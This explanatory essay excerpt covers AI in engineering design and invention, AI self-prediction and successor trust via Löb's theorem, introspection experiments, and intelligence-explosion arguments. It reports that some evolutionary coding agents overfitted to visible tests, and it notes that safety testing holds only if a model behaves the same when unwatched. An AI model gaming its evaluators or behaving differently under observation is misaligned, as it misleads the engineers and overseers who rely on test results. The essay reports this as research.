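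Each kind of data can therefore help show why predictions fail. If accuracy rises when researchers add more children, the earlier predictions were below the ceiling for that information. If it rises only when they add variables, the ceiling was low because the data lacked something measurable. Researchers can also shorten the time between the data and the outcome. If predictions of grades at fifteen became much better with data from age fourteen, much of the earlier error would come from events after the original data were collected. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal for life outcomes in surveys like this one, with possible exceptions where the gap is very short or a past outcome is a good guide to the next. Someone's vote may be an exception when the forecaster knows which party she has long felt close to.

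Researchers can sometimes measure the ceiling on accuracy directly. If they know only four yes-or-no facts about each child, there are just 16 possible combinations, and on average about 130 of the 2,121 children would share each one. The spread of grades within each group is then a good estimate of the error that would remain in even the best prediction from those four facts. With 12,942 variables, no two children are likely to match, so this method fails. The winning R² of 0.19 means the ceiling for grades is at least about that high, but researchers can't tell from it how much higher the ceiling is. For survey answers, they can get a rough idea of the limit by asking the same person twice, but they can't repeat a childhood to see how much the grades would vary.

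Companies and governments hold records on far more people than any survey covers, and an AI system with access to them could have more cases and more variables. Lundberg and colleagues warn that such records may be less useful for prediction than answers to questions researchers chose for the purpose. When Bella was nine, good medical records might have improved an estimate of the risk that her father would die before she turned fifteen, but whether he would die by then would still have been uncertain.

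## How far can AI design and invent without new experiments?

Engineers can often test a design hundreds of times before building it, because a computer can calculate how it will behave. How much engineering work AI can take over depends largely on how much of it can be tested this way.

Developing a new product takes several steps. To make a model rocket, a designer first sets the requirements, such as how high it should fly and how much it can cost. She then proposes a concept (say, one stage, three fins and a parachute behind the nose cone) and works out the details, such as the thickness of each wall. Next she simulates the flight, builds the rocket, launches it and revises the design to fix whatever went wrong. AI has made the most progress on working out the details of designs that a computer can score, and on revising them.

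### Propose, score, keep the best

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. It starts with a simple program and an evaluator, which is software that scores candidate programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user usually supplies the evaluator. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the better programs so far, and the model proposes changes. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, the system stores them in a database, and the cycle repeats. The system uses a fast model to generate many ideas and a slower, stronger model to generate fewer but better ones.

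AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers, a basic operation in computing, using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 grid is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method, which also works for complex numbers, uses only 2% fewer multiplications than that, but according to Google DeepMind nobody had beaten Strassen in this setting before. A computer can check such a method exactly by multiplying out the algebra.

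The company also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Other AI systems have advanced quickly in mathematics too: on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

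Google has used many of AlphaEvolve's programs. Google DeepMind's follow-up a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), adds results from other companies and sciences.

| Task | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to Google's computers | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide |
| A core calculation in training Gemini models | 23% faster |
| Finding workable power-grid settings with a neural network | Success rate up from 14% to over 88% |
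| Detecting variants in DNA | 30% fewer errors |
| Planning delivery routes for FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |

These are the company's own figures for its best cases. A large gain on one component can also be a small gain overall. If the calculation in the second row runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19% less time. But Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, so the calculation must have taken up about a twentieth of that time.

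AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google accepted the change after verifying that the new circuit still calculated correctly. Digital circuits suit this method because software can check their logic before anyone makes the chip.

Other developers have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source one matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The method therefore doesn't depend on Google's own models.

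### What the search changes

A better score doesn't show that a system has invented anything, since it may only have adjusted numbers in an old program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that work like AlphaEvolve. Each run had 100 rounds, and the 16 tasks came from mathematics and programming contests.

The most common edits adjusted constants, but edits were more likely to raise the score if they changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. The best program at the end typically had only four to six ancestors, so most of the 100 rounds contributed nothing to it.

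This waste matters little when a trial takes seconds, but it would matter a great deal if each trial required building a device and testing it for a week.

Some programs had also adapted to the evaluator instead of the task. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that they had improved on the visible tests but not in general. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its visible score had gone up. An engineer who relied on the visible score would have chosen a worse program without knowing it.

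### Porting Bun

Software allows fast trials on a much larger scale. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in the programming language Zig in 2021. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Sumner described how he had used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from Zig to Rust.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel to rewrite 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Every batch of changes went through two reviews for faults. Even so, none of the code compiled at first, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

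Sumner isn't a neutral source, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He says that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any public release at the time, which supports Sumner's claim. This shows that the new version works well enough for a widely used product, but not how many new bugs it contains.

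Translating a program is an unusually favourable case because the old program already defines what the new one should do in nearly every situation, so nobody had to work out the requirements. Most engineering projects don't start with a finished product that already does what the customer wants.

### Finding out what people want

AlphaEvolve relies on its users to describe the goal in ordinary language and choose how to score a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. Google DeepMind, however, set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. A mathematical problem usually comes with a precise statement of what counts as a solution.

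Suppose a company asks for shorter delivery routes, and the winning program sends one driver out for fourteen hours. The company never mentioned working hours because no human planner would have proposed such a route. Someone can add a limit, but the next program may break another unstated requirement. Working out these requirements is a step of engineering design that partly depends on modelling people, as with the transit network that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. A better simulator of lorries and roads won't identify them.

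Language models can help by drafting requirements or asking about cases the client has forgotten. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, Cunha Jr, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) include requirements analysis among the work AI is already changing. But they think AI systems that carry out long engineering tasks still depend on people to define their objectives, and on physical models and checks of the results.

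### Detailing a physical design

When the requirements for a design are already stated, researchers can measure how often AI meets them. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 101 design tasks from nine fields of engineering. One type of task is to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Infinitely many controllers would work, so software simulates each proposed controller and checks whether it reacts fast enough and remains stable, rather than comparing it with an answer key.

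The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time, with three separate attempts at each task. Results varied widely between fields.

| Field | Number of tasks | Best pass rate of any model tested on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 69% |
| Structures | 13 | 50% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 47% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 38% |
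| Control | 18 | 35% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 29% |
| Analog chips | 5 | 0% |

The study doesn't compare the models with human engineers, but every task comes with a reference design that meets all the requirements, so the low scores can't be explained by impossible tasks. No model succeeded at designing analog chips, which process continuously varying signals, though five tasks are too few to say much about the field as a whole. The models date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-6 Astra's work on the stent suggests that later models would do better, especially if they can run a simulation and try again.

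Each attempt at a task in this test was independent, so the test didn't show how well a model revises a design. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) tested this with simulated rockets. Language models chose the motor, the materials and the shape of every part, saw how the rocket performed, then proposed a new design. An experienced competitor in university rocket contests did the same tasks with the same software. The score, out of 100, combined accuracy, cost and safety.

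| Designer | Best score for reaching a height of 3,048 m | Best score for landing on a distant target |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Best general-purpose model | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Small model trained on the simulator's scores | 80.0 | 95.6 |

On the height task, Claude 3.7's first design scored 63 and the expert's scored 44. But the expert reached 76.6 by the fifth attempt, while Claude was still slightly behind after 30 attempts. The general-purpose models seemed to have a lot of knowledge about rockets but not to be good at learning from a failed design.

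Reinforcement learning largely removed this weakness. Simonds trained a model with seven billion weights, tiny by current standards, on about 3,000 simulated rockets. It learned to land a rocket within 12 metres of the target, and it beat the expert on both tasks. Accuracy made up three quarters of the landing score, so the model's four-point lead over the expert in landing would correspond to about 300 metres if it came entirely from landing closer to the target.

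A single expert with ten attempts is a weak standard, as Simonds acknowledges, and a team of professionals might have scored higher. The result fits the view that AI masters checkable tasks first. However, the model needed 3,000 simulated launches to learn the task, which would be impractical with real rockets.

### Four rockets that flew

In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) built and launched rockets that an AI system had helped design. Having seen Simonds's results, they used ordinary software for exact calculations instead of leaving the model to revise its designs by reasoning about simulation results. The language model runs a flight simulator, writes the code that defines each part's shape, and uses 3D-printing software to estimate its weight.

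The weight matters because it affects stability, which rocket builders measure as

distance between the centre of gravity and the centre of pressure / diameter of the body

where the centre of pressure is the point at which the air's sideways forces balance. If the result is too low, the rocket may tumble, and if it is too high, it tends to turn into the wind. Pak and colleagues aimed for 1.00 to 1.25. Their first rocket had a stability of 1.26 and was 101.6 mm wide, so the two points were 128 mm apart. A heavier nose cone or a lighter tail would have changed that distance.

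People did the physical work. They printed the parts (one took four days), adjusted them to fit, installed the motors and parachutes, and launched all four rockets on 3 May 2026.

| Rocket | Predicted height | Measured height | What happened after the ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339 m | 276 m | The charge that released the parachute split the body |
| 2 | 334 m | Not measured | The parachute section failed to separate, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed |
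| 3 | 474 m | Not measured | Landed in a tree, fit to fly again |
| 4 | 570 m | 479 m | Landed in a field, fit to fly again |

All four rockets flew stably, and two came back in reusable condition. Two successes in four launches are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 93%. The team also didn't launch any rockets that people had designed without AI, so the test can't show whether the system did better or worse than an ordinary hobbyist.

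Both failures happened during recovery. The flight simulator could predict the rocket's path, but none of the three main software tools calculates whether an explosive charge will crack a printed plastic tube. More runs of the same simulations would not have revealed the problem. Someone could simulate the charge and the tube, but only after thinking of that failure and measuring the strength of the printed plastic.

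The errors in height are easier to correct. The two rockets that carried instruments reached 81% and 84% of their predicted heights, so the team could multiply the next prediction by about 0.83 and probably come closer. Errors this large aren't inevitable, since Simonds reports that the simulator in the earlier study had predicted heights to within 2% on several documented flights.

Fixing the first rocket's design would take more work. A thicker wall adds weight, which shifts the centre of gravity and requires another round of simulation. AI can do most of this quickly, but the team won't know whether the new wall is strong enough until they set off another charge inside it.

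### From one device to a factory

A company that wants to sell a product has to make it reliably thousands of times. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes obstacles to using AI for this. Factory data is often noisy or incomplete, and comes in inconsistent formats. Many processes follow physical laws that a model can't easily learn from data alone. Engineers may also be unable to tell why a model gave an answer, which makes them reluctant to trust it when a mistake could be dangerous.

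Models also tend to do poorly outside the conditions they were trained on. Suppose a model is trained to spot faulty parts on one 3D printer. On another printer, with a different camera and a worn nozzle, good parts may look different and the model may reject them. To correct this, someone has to collect and label examples from the second printer. More capable AI might need fewer examples, but it would still need measurements to determine how the nozzle has worn.

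Some of these barriers have more to do with organisation than intelligence. A company could adopt a common data format without any advance in AI. Other barriers exist because faulty products can do harm. Cunha Jr and colleagues argue that accurate predictions aren't enough for engineering, where somebody has to validate a design, state how uncertain its performance is and take responsibility for it. An aircraft part may therefore need lengthy tests even if an AI system designed it correctly the first time, because people don't yet have reason to trust the design.

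One contributor to their paper, the engineer Americo Scotti, asks who will supply AI with knowledge in the long run. If companies rely on AI and stop measuring materials themselves, AI will have less data to draw on when somebody invents a new alloy.

### Choosing what to try

The projects described so far began with a goal someone had already chosen. An inventor also has to decide which idea deserves months of work. AI might help without new experiments, because some discoveries are already implicit in published results.

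*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives an example from 1986. Don Swanson noticed that one body of research linked fish oil to blood thickness, and another linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. Nobody had published a direct link between fish oil and Raynaud's. Swanson combined the two sets of findings and suggested that fish oil might help.

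A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, far more than people could ever compare. A language model can search for promising pairs and read them closely. But most of the resulting ideas will be wrong, and finding out which ones are right takes a trial with patients. Because the search makes ideas easier to produce but doesn't make trials any cheaper, choosing well between ideas becomes more important.

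AI can also run some experiments itself. King helped develop Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, carried them out and interpreted the results. Its successor, Eve, tested compounds that might become drugs. Such laboratories use the results of each experiment to choose the next, which removes much of the human labour but doesn't shorten the time yeast takes to grow.

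King thinks that machines can already do each part of science, and that the main remaining problem is combining them. He still considers people better than machines at understanding the physical world and at telling important questions from merely manageable ones. He also says that scientists have an advantage over people in business or politics because "nature is honest". A chemical may behave in confusing ways, but it never tries to deceive the chemist, as a customer or an opponent might.

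### Forecasting scientific advances

To choose well, an inventor has to judge what is likely to work. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested frontier AI models on this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), using questions about 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a type of compound strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their side effects. Researchers did show this, but GPT-5.4 answered no, partly on the grounds that such a specific claim was unlikely to come true by that date.

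Other questions listed four technical approaches to a problem and asked which would succeed. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time on advances made after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right on only 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57.0%.

GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to propose an approach itself. Its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the method researchers used. A different method might also have worked, but nobody tried the model's proposals, so the test can't show how many would have succeeded.

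The yes-or-no result is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 got only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, some of which it had probably read about, so a poor ability to foresee discoveries can't explain that score. Many of the false claims were real findings with a detail changed, and a model may remember an article but not that detail. The questions therefore measure more than forecasting, though a score no better than guessing still gives little reason to trust the model's judgement.

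Wu and colleagues also gave people and a model the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. The people answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model, and chose the right approach 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. This shows that the answers were at least partly predictable. But the model was GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. In the main test, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 26 points at choosing the right approach. A similar gain here would nearly close the gap with people. GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions, so people may still be ahead on those. However, the people answered after the advances had happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the outcome.

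### Where the remaining work lies

For a program with precise requirements and good tests, AI can now do most of the work from concept to finished product, as it did with Bun. For a rocket or a stent, AI can work out the details and run the simulations, but people still have to build it and find out what the simulations left out. For a painkiller that works in a new way, existing simulations may leave out most of what matters.

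More money can shorten some waits by letting a company run tests in parallel. It helps less when each trial depends on the last, or when a part has to survive ten years of use. Money alone also won't show an engineer what her customers would object to, though it can pay for more interviews and prototypes.

AI can already eliminate many physical trials, but not all of them. Pak's first rocket was version 38 of its design, and the earlier versions needed no launch. The version that flew still split in two, and its designers learned how only from the wreckage. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology would need simulations good enough to predict such failures in machines that nobody has built.

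## How well can an AI reason about its own design?

An AI system that designs another AI system is making software, so it can test a new version as soon as computers are free to run it, without a launch site or a 3D printer. But unlike a rocket, the new system may be smarter than its designer.

Self-modelling includes three problems that needn't be equally hard. An AI system may have to predict its own behaviour, such as whether it will manage to repair a program. It may have to understand its own mechanism, meaning which of its internal calculations produce its behaviour. Or it may have to design a better successor. A chess player can often predict which positions will confuse her without knowing anything about neurons, and people keep designing better language models though they can't explain how the old ones work.

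### Predictions that defeat themselves

Logic rules out perfect self-prediction for some programs. Suppose someone claims to have a program, Predict, that can read the text of any program and always work out whether it will output 0 or 1. A sceptic can refute this by writing a program called Contrary, which contains Predict and a copy of its own text. Contrary works as follows:

1. It runs Predict on Contrary's text.
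2. If the answer is 1, it outputs 0.
3. If the answer is 0, it outputs 1.

Any answer Predict gives about Contrary is wrong, and if Predict runs forever without answering, it has also failed. So a program like Predict cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

An AI system is in Contrary's position if it can learn what it has predicted about itself and then do the opposite. People can do this too, as when a woman hears that she is about to order tea and orders coffee instead. A similar difficulty arises in forecasting turnout when voters react to the forecast so sharply at some threshold that every possible forecast is wrong.

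As with turnout, the contradiction disappears if Contrary reacts gradually to the prediction. Suppose Predict gives a probability *q* that Contrary will output 1, and Contrary then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. The prediction is correct only if *q* = 1 − *q*, which means *q* = 0.5. That prediction is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone guess which output Contrary will give.

A system can't always predict its own actions by running an exact copy of itself, even if it isn't trying to defy the prediction. If the system runs a copy before it acts, the copy must also run a copy before it acts, and so on without end. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys difficulties of this kind for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, so the model usually has to leave things out.

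### Trusting a successor

An AI system can't predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a paper introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015). The system therefore has to reason about the successor in more general terms.

People already reason about machines whose exact actions they can't predict. *Vingean reflection*, an explanation on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. Deep Blue's makers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning.

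An agent that wanted certainty might look for a mathematical proof that its successor is safe. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this runs into a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let *T* be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □*P* for "*T* can prove *P*". Löb's theorem states that if *T* can prove "if *T* can prove *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can prove *P* itself. In symbols,

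if *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then *T* ⊢ *P*

where ⊢ means "proves". One might have expected *T* to vouch for its own proofs of any statement, whether or not it had found such a proof. In fact *T* can do this only for statements that it can already prove.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *T* can prove this sentence, then *P*".

1. If *T* can prove *S*, it can prove □*S* → *P*, because that is what *S* means. It can also prove □*S*, by checking its proof of *S*. Together these give a proof of *P*.
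2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *T* proves □*P* → *P*. It therefore proves □*S* → *P*.
4. But □*S* → *P* is what *S* means, so *T* has now proved *S*, and can prove □*S*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give a proof of *P*.

Now suppose an agent acts only when *T* proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It doesn't know which actions the successor will consider. To approve the successor, it has to prove for every possible action *b* that

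□(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe

By Löb's theorem, *T* could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If *T* proves only true statements, it can't prove this, so the agent can't approve a successor as trusting as itself.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can only approve a successor whose system is weaker still, so each generation can prove less than the last.

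### Why the limits leave room

A system can still predict itself well most of the time. The diagonal argument shows that some failures must occur, but not that they are common. Most tasks don't reward a system for doing the opposite of what it predicted. For example, a program that estimates whether it can fix a bug has no reason to fail on purpose when the estimate is high.

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove, but it doesn't stop anyone from testing a successor. Suppose a developer picks 300 tasks at random from the work a new model will do, and the model makes no serious mistake on any of them. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 1%, the chance of this result would be about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. This conclusion holds only for the kind of work she sampled, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

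Tests are a poor substitute for proof if a system changes itself very often. With a one-in-a-billion chance of a disastrous mistake in each of a billion changes, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63%

and showing by tests alone that the risk per change is that low would take about three billion of them. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a program which modifies itself should have to supply a proof with each change. Such a proof can show that the changed program keeps some precisely stated property, without showing that the proof system is reliable in general. This would suit a rule such as "never overwrite this file". Nobody has stated "good at biology" or "honest" precisely enough to prove it.

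MIRI also thought real systems were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs because they thought proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Language models don't choose their actions by proof, so researchers have to test their self-knowledge by experiment.

### Predicting success and failure

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggested that it had some information about itself that wasn't in the records. This result held only on simple tasks.

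*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives another possible explanation, that the two models simply differ. Suppose one model was trained on British text and the other on American text. The British model might correctly predict that it will write "colour" only because it uses British spelling everywhere, including in the prediction. The paper also notes that Binder's models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection. In the paper's own tests, on grammar and word prediction, models didn't show introspection.

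A more practical test is whether a model can predict which tasks it will succeed at. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude models seemed to be improving.

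In another experiment, the models received a series of nine offers of work. A model earned $1 if it accepted a task and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. With a chance *p* of success, accepting is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

dollars on average. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even, while one that knew exactly what it could do would average 50 cents an offer.

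GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and earned almost nothing, even though it could see its earlier failures. Claude's Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more offers, and their profits rose. They had mainly become more cautious, and weren't much better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

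The third experiment used 499 longer, multi-step programming tasks. All the Sonnet models grew more overconfident about their chances of success as they worked, and only one of the ten models, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

Nobody gave people the same tasks, so these results don't show that people know themselves better. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models judged their chances of success about as well as people did, or better. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old.

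Questions about style and behaviour give similar results. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tests whether models can predict their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a request or which words they would associate with a given word. The models generally did poorly, and larger ones weren't consistently better. The researchers suspect the limitation is fundamental, because a model can't run itself before answering.

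A harness could remove much of that limitation by letting the model send the question to a copy of itself and read the reply. This takes almost no work for a short question, but for a week-long project it takes as much work as doing the project, so the model still needs to judge its chances of success in advance. The experiments with longer tasks found the least improvement in this kind of judgment.

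### Noticing an injected thought

Predicting behaviour doesn't require observing what happens inside the network. In 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested whether language models can observe their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Activations change with every word, while the network's weights stay fixed. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a known concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey 2026).

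In one trial, the pattern came from text written entirely in capitals. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it seemed to detect a thought related to loudness or shouting. It said this before the pattern had affected its writing, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own words.

According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Opus 4.1 identified about 20% of 50 injected concepts in tests. A random pick from a list of the 50 would be right 2% of the time. VentureBeat reports that models often failed to detect weak injections and that strong ones took over their answers. Some versions of the models also reported injected thoughts when there were none. Lindsey said the task was unusually hard for the models because their training had included nothing like it.

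Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. They found that a model can often detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. When it guesses, it tends to name common, concrete things such as an apple. A model may therefore be right that something has changed but make up its answer about what changed.

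This is real information about an internal state, but there is very little of it. Researchers could also check the answer because they had already identified the injected pattern. They usually have no such way to check a model's account of why it gave a piece of advice.

### Reading one's own weights

An AI system might do better by studying its weights directly, which people can't do with their brains. But a language model uses its weights to answer a question without seeing them, much as a person uses her neurons. To study them, it would need someone to give it the file that contains them.

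Reading the file of a model's weights would help little. A moderately sized model with 70 billion weights would take about 2,200 years to read at one weight per second. A computer can search the weights much faster, but no single weight has a meaning of its own.

A tiny network might multiply a positive number *x* by 3 and then by 2, giving 6*x*. A network that multiplies by 1 and then by 6 behaves the same way, so the 3 in the first network doesn't stand for anything. The units in a layer of 1,000 can also go in any order without changing the network's behaviour, provided that their connections move with them. The behaviour depends on how the weights work together, and each weight may take part in very many different calculations.

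To understand itself, an AI system therefore has to experiment, as Lindsey did. Unlike a neuroscientist, it can copy the network exactly, change one activation, run the same sentence again and compare the results, and it can repeat this thousands of times without harming anyone. If it predicts that removing some part will stop the model from rhyming, it can test that within seconds. The hard part is finding a description of the network that is short enough to understand and still accurate in new situations. The system would face the same difficulty with any other network of that size.

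### Yudkowsky's case for compounding returns

Designing a successor doesn't require this understanding. A developer can change the training method, train a new model and keep the change if the new model does better. If AI systems can do that work, each may help to build a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom relies on the same process when he claims that self-improvement would give an AI system all the skills it lacks.

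Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turns Good's idea into a question about returns on investment. When a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, how much further improvement does each improvement make possible? If the answer is *k* times as much every time, the total gain from an initial improvement of 1 is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

which comes to 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *k* = 0.9 it is 10. Once *k* exceeds 1, the sum has no limit. With *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement is about 117 times as large as the first one.

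Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. He uses the reactor to explain the idea and doesn't claim that minds work the same way.

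He describes three possibilities. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so fast that reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. For example, suppose work of *w* produces a return of log₁₀(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the first return is 3. Adding that to the original work gives a return of log₁₀(1,003), or about 3.0013. Adding 3.0013 instead of 3 then changes the result by less than a millionth. In a "combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually as part of the world economy. In an "explosion", a system improves itself quickly because it can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

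Yudkowsky finds an intelligence explosion plausible partly because of human evolution. *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from its small-brained ancestors, so the later gains in intelligence apparently didn't require vastly more evolutionary work. People have since gained enormously from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or rewrite how their neurons work, while an AI system could do the equivalent of both.

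He calls his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified" and acknowledges that nobody knows how hard it is to improve an AI system's methods of thinking. Unlike evolution, AI development also requires buying chips. Even if good ideas for AI stay easy to find, developers may have to train a large model to learn which of them work.

### Waiting for computers

Suppose the first in a series of AI systems takes six months of research and a six-month wait for experiments and training. Each system halves the research time for the next, but the wait stays the same. Research for any number of generations would total less than twelve months, but each generation would still need the six-month wait, so ten would take about six years. The wait slows growth as the delayed neutrons do in the reactor, but better AI doesn't remove it in this example.

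A cleverer researcher might still shorten the process by getting the same answer from a smaller experiment, or by finding a way to train an equally good model with less computing. Those who expect an intelligence explosion have to assume that such savings will keep coming. Computing power would set the pace, as others expect, only if the savings ran out or if bigger experiments always taught researchers something that small ones don't.

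OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence that the company's researchers are short of computing power. In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's most capable model, and the computing power that researchers used for models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. They used more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so there must have been plenty of other experiments waiting to be run. OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

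People can hold up the work as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If writing code takes up half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project is finished only 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would be finished at most twice as fast.

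Estimates of the overall gain in speed are therefore much lower than the amount of code suggests. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI had the same effect at Anthropic as making its staff work about 1.55 times as fast. Progress would speed up less if it also depends on computing power. For example, if progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power, and computing power stays the same, then multiplying labour by 1.55 makes progress only about 1.24 times as fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

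### What the companies report

Both estimates predate the figures that the two largest developers published in September 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it uses, which Epoch AI devised.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
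|---|---|---|
| AL3 or higher | AI does at least large parts of a task, under close direction | Over 90% |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use alone | None |

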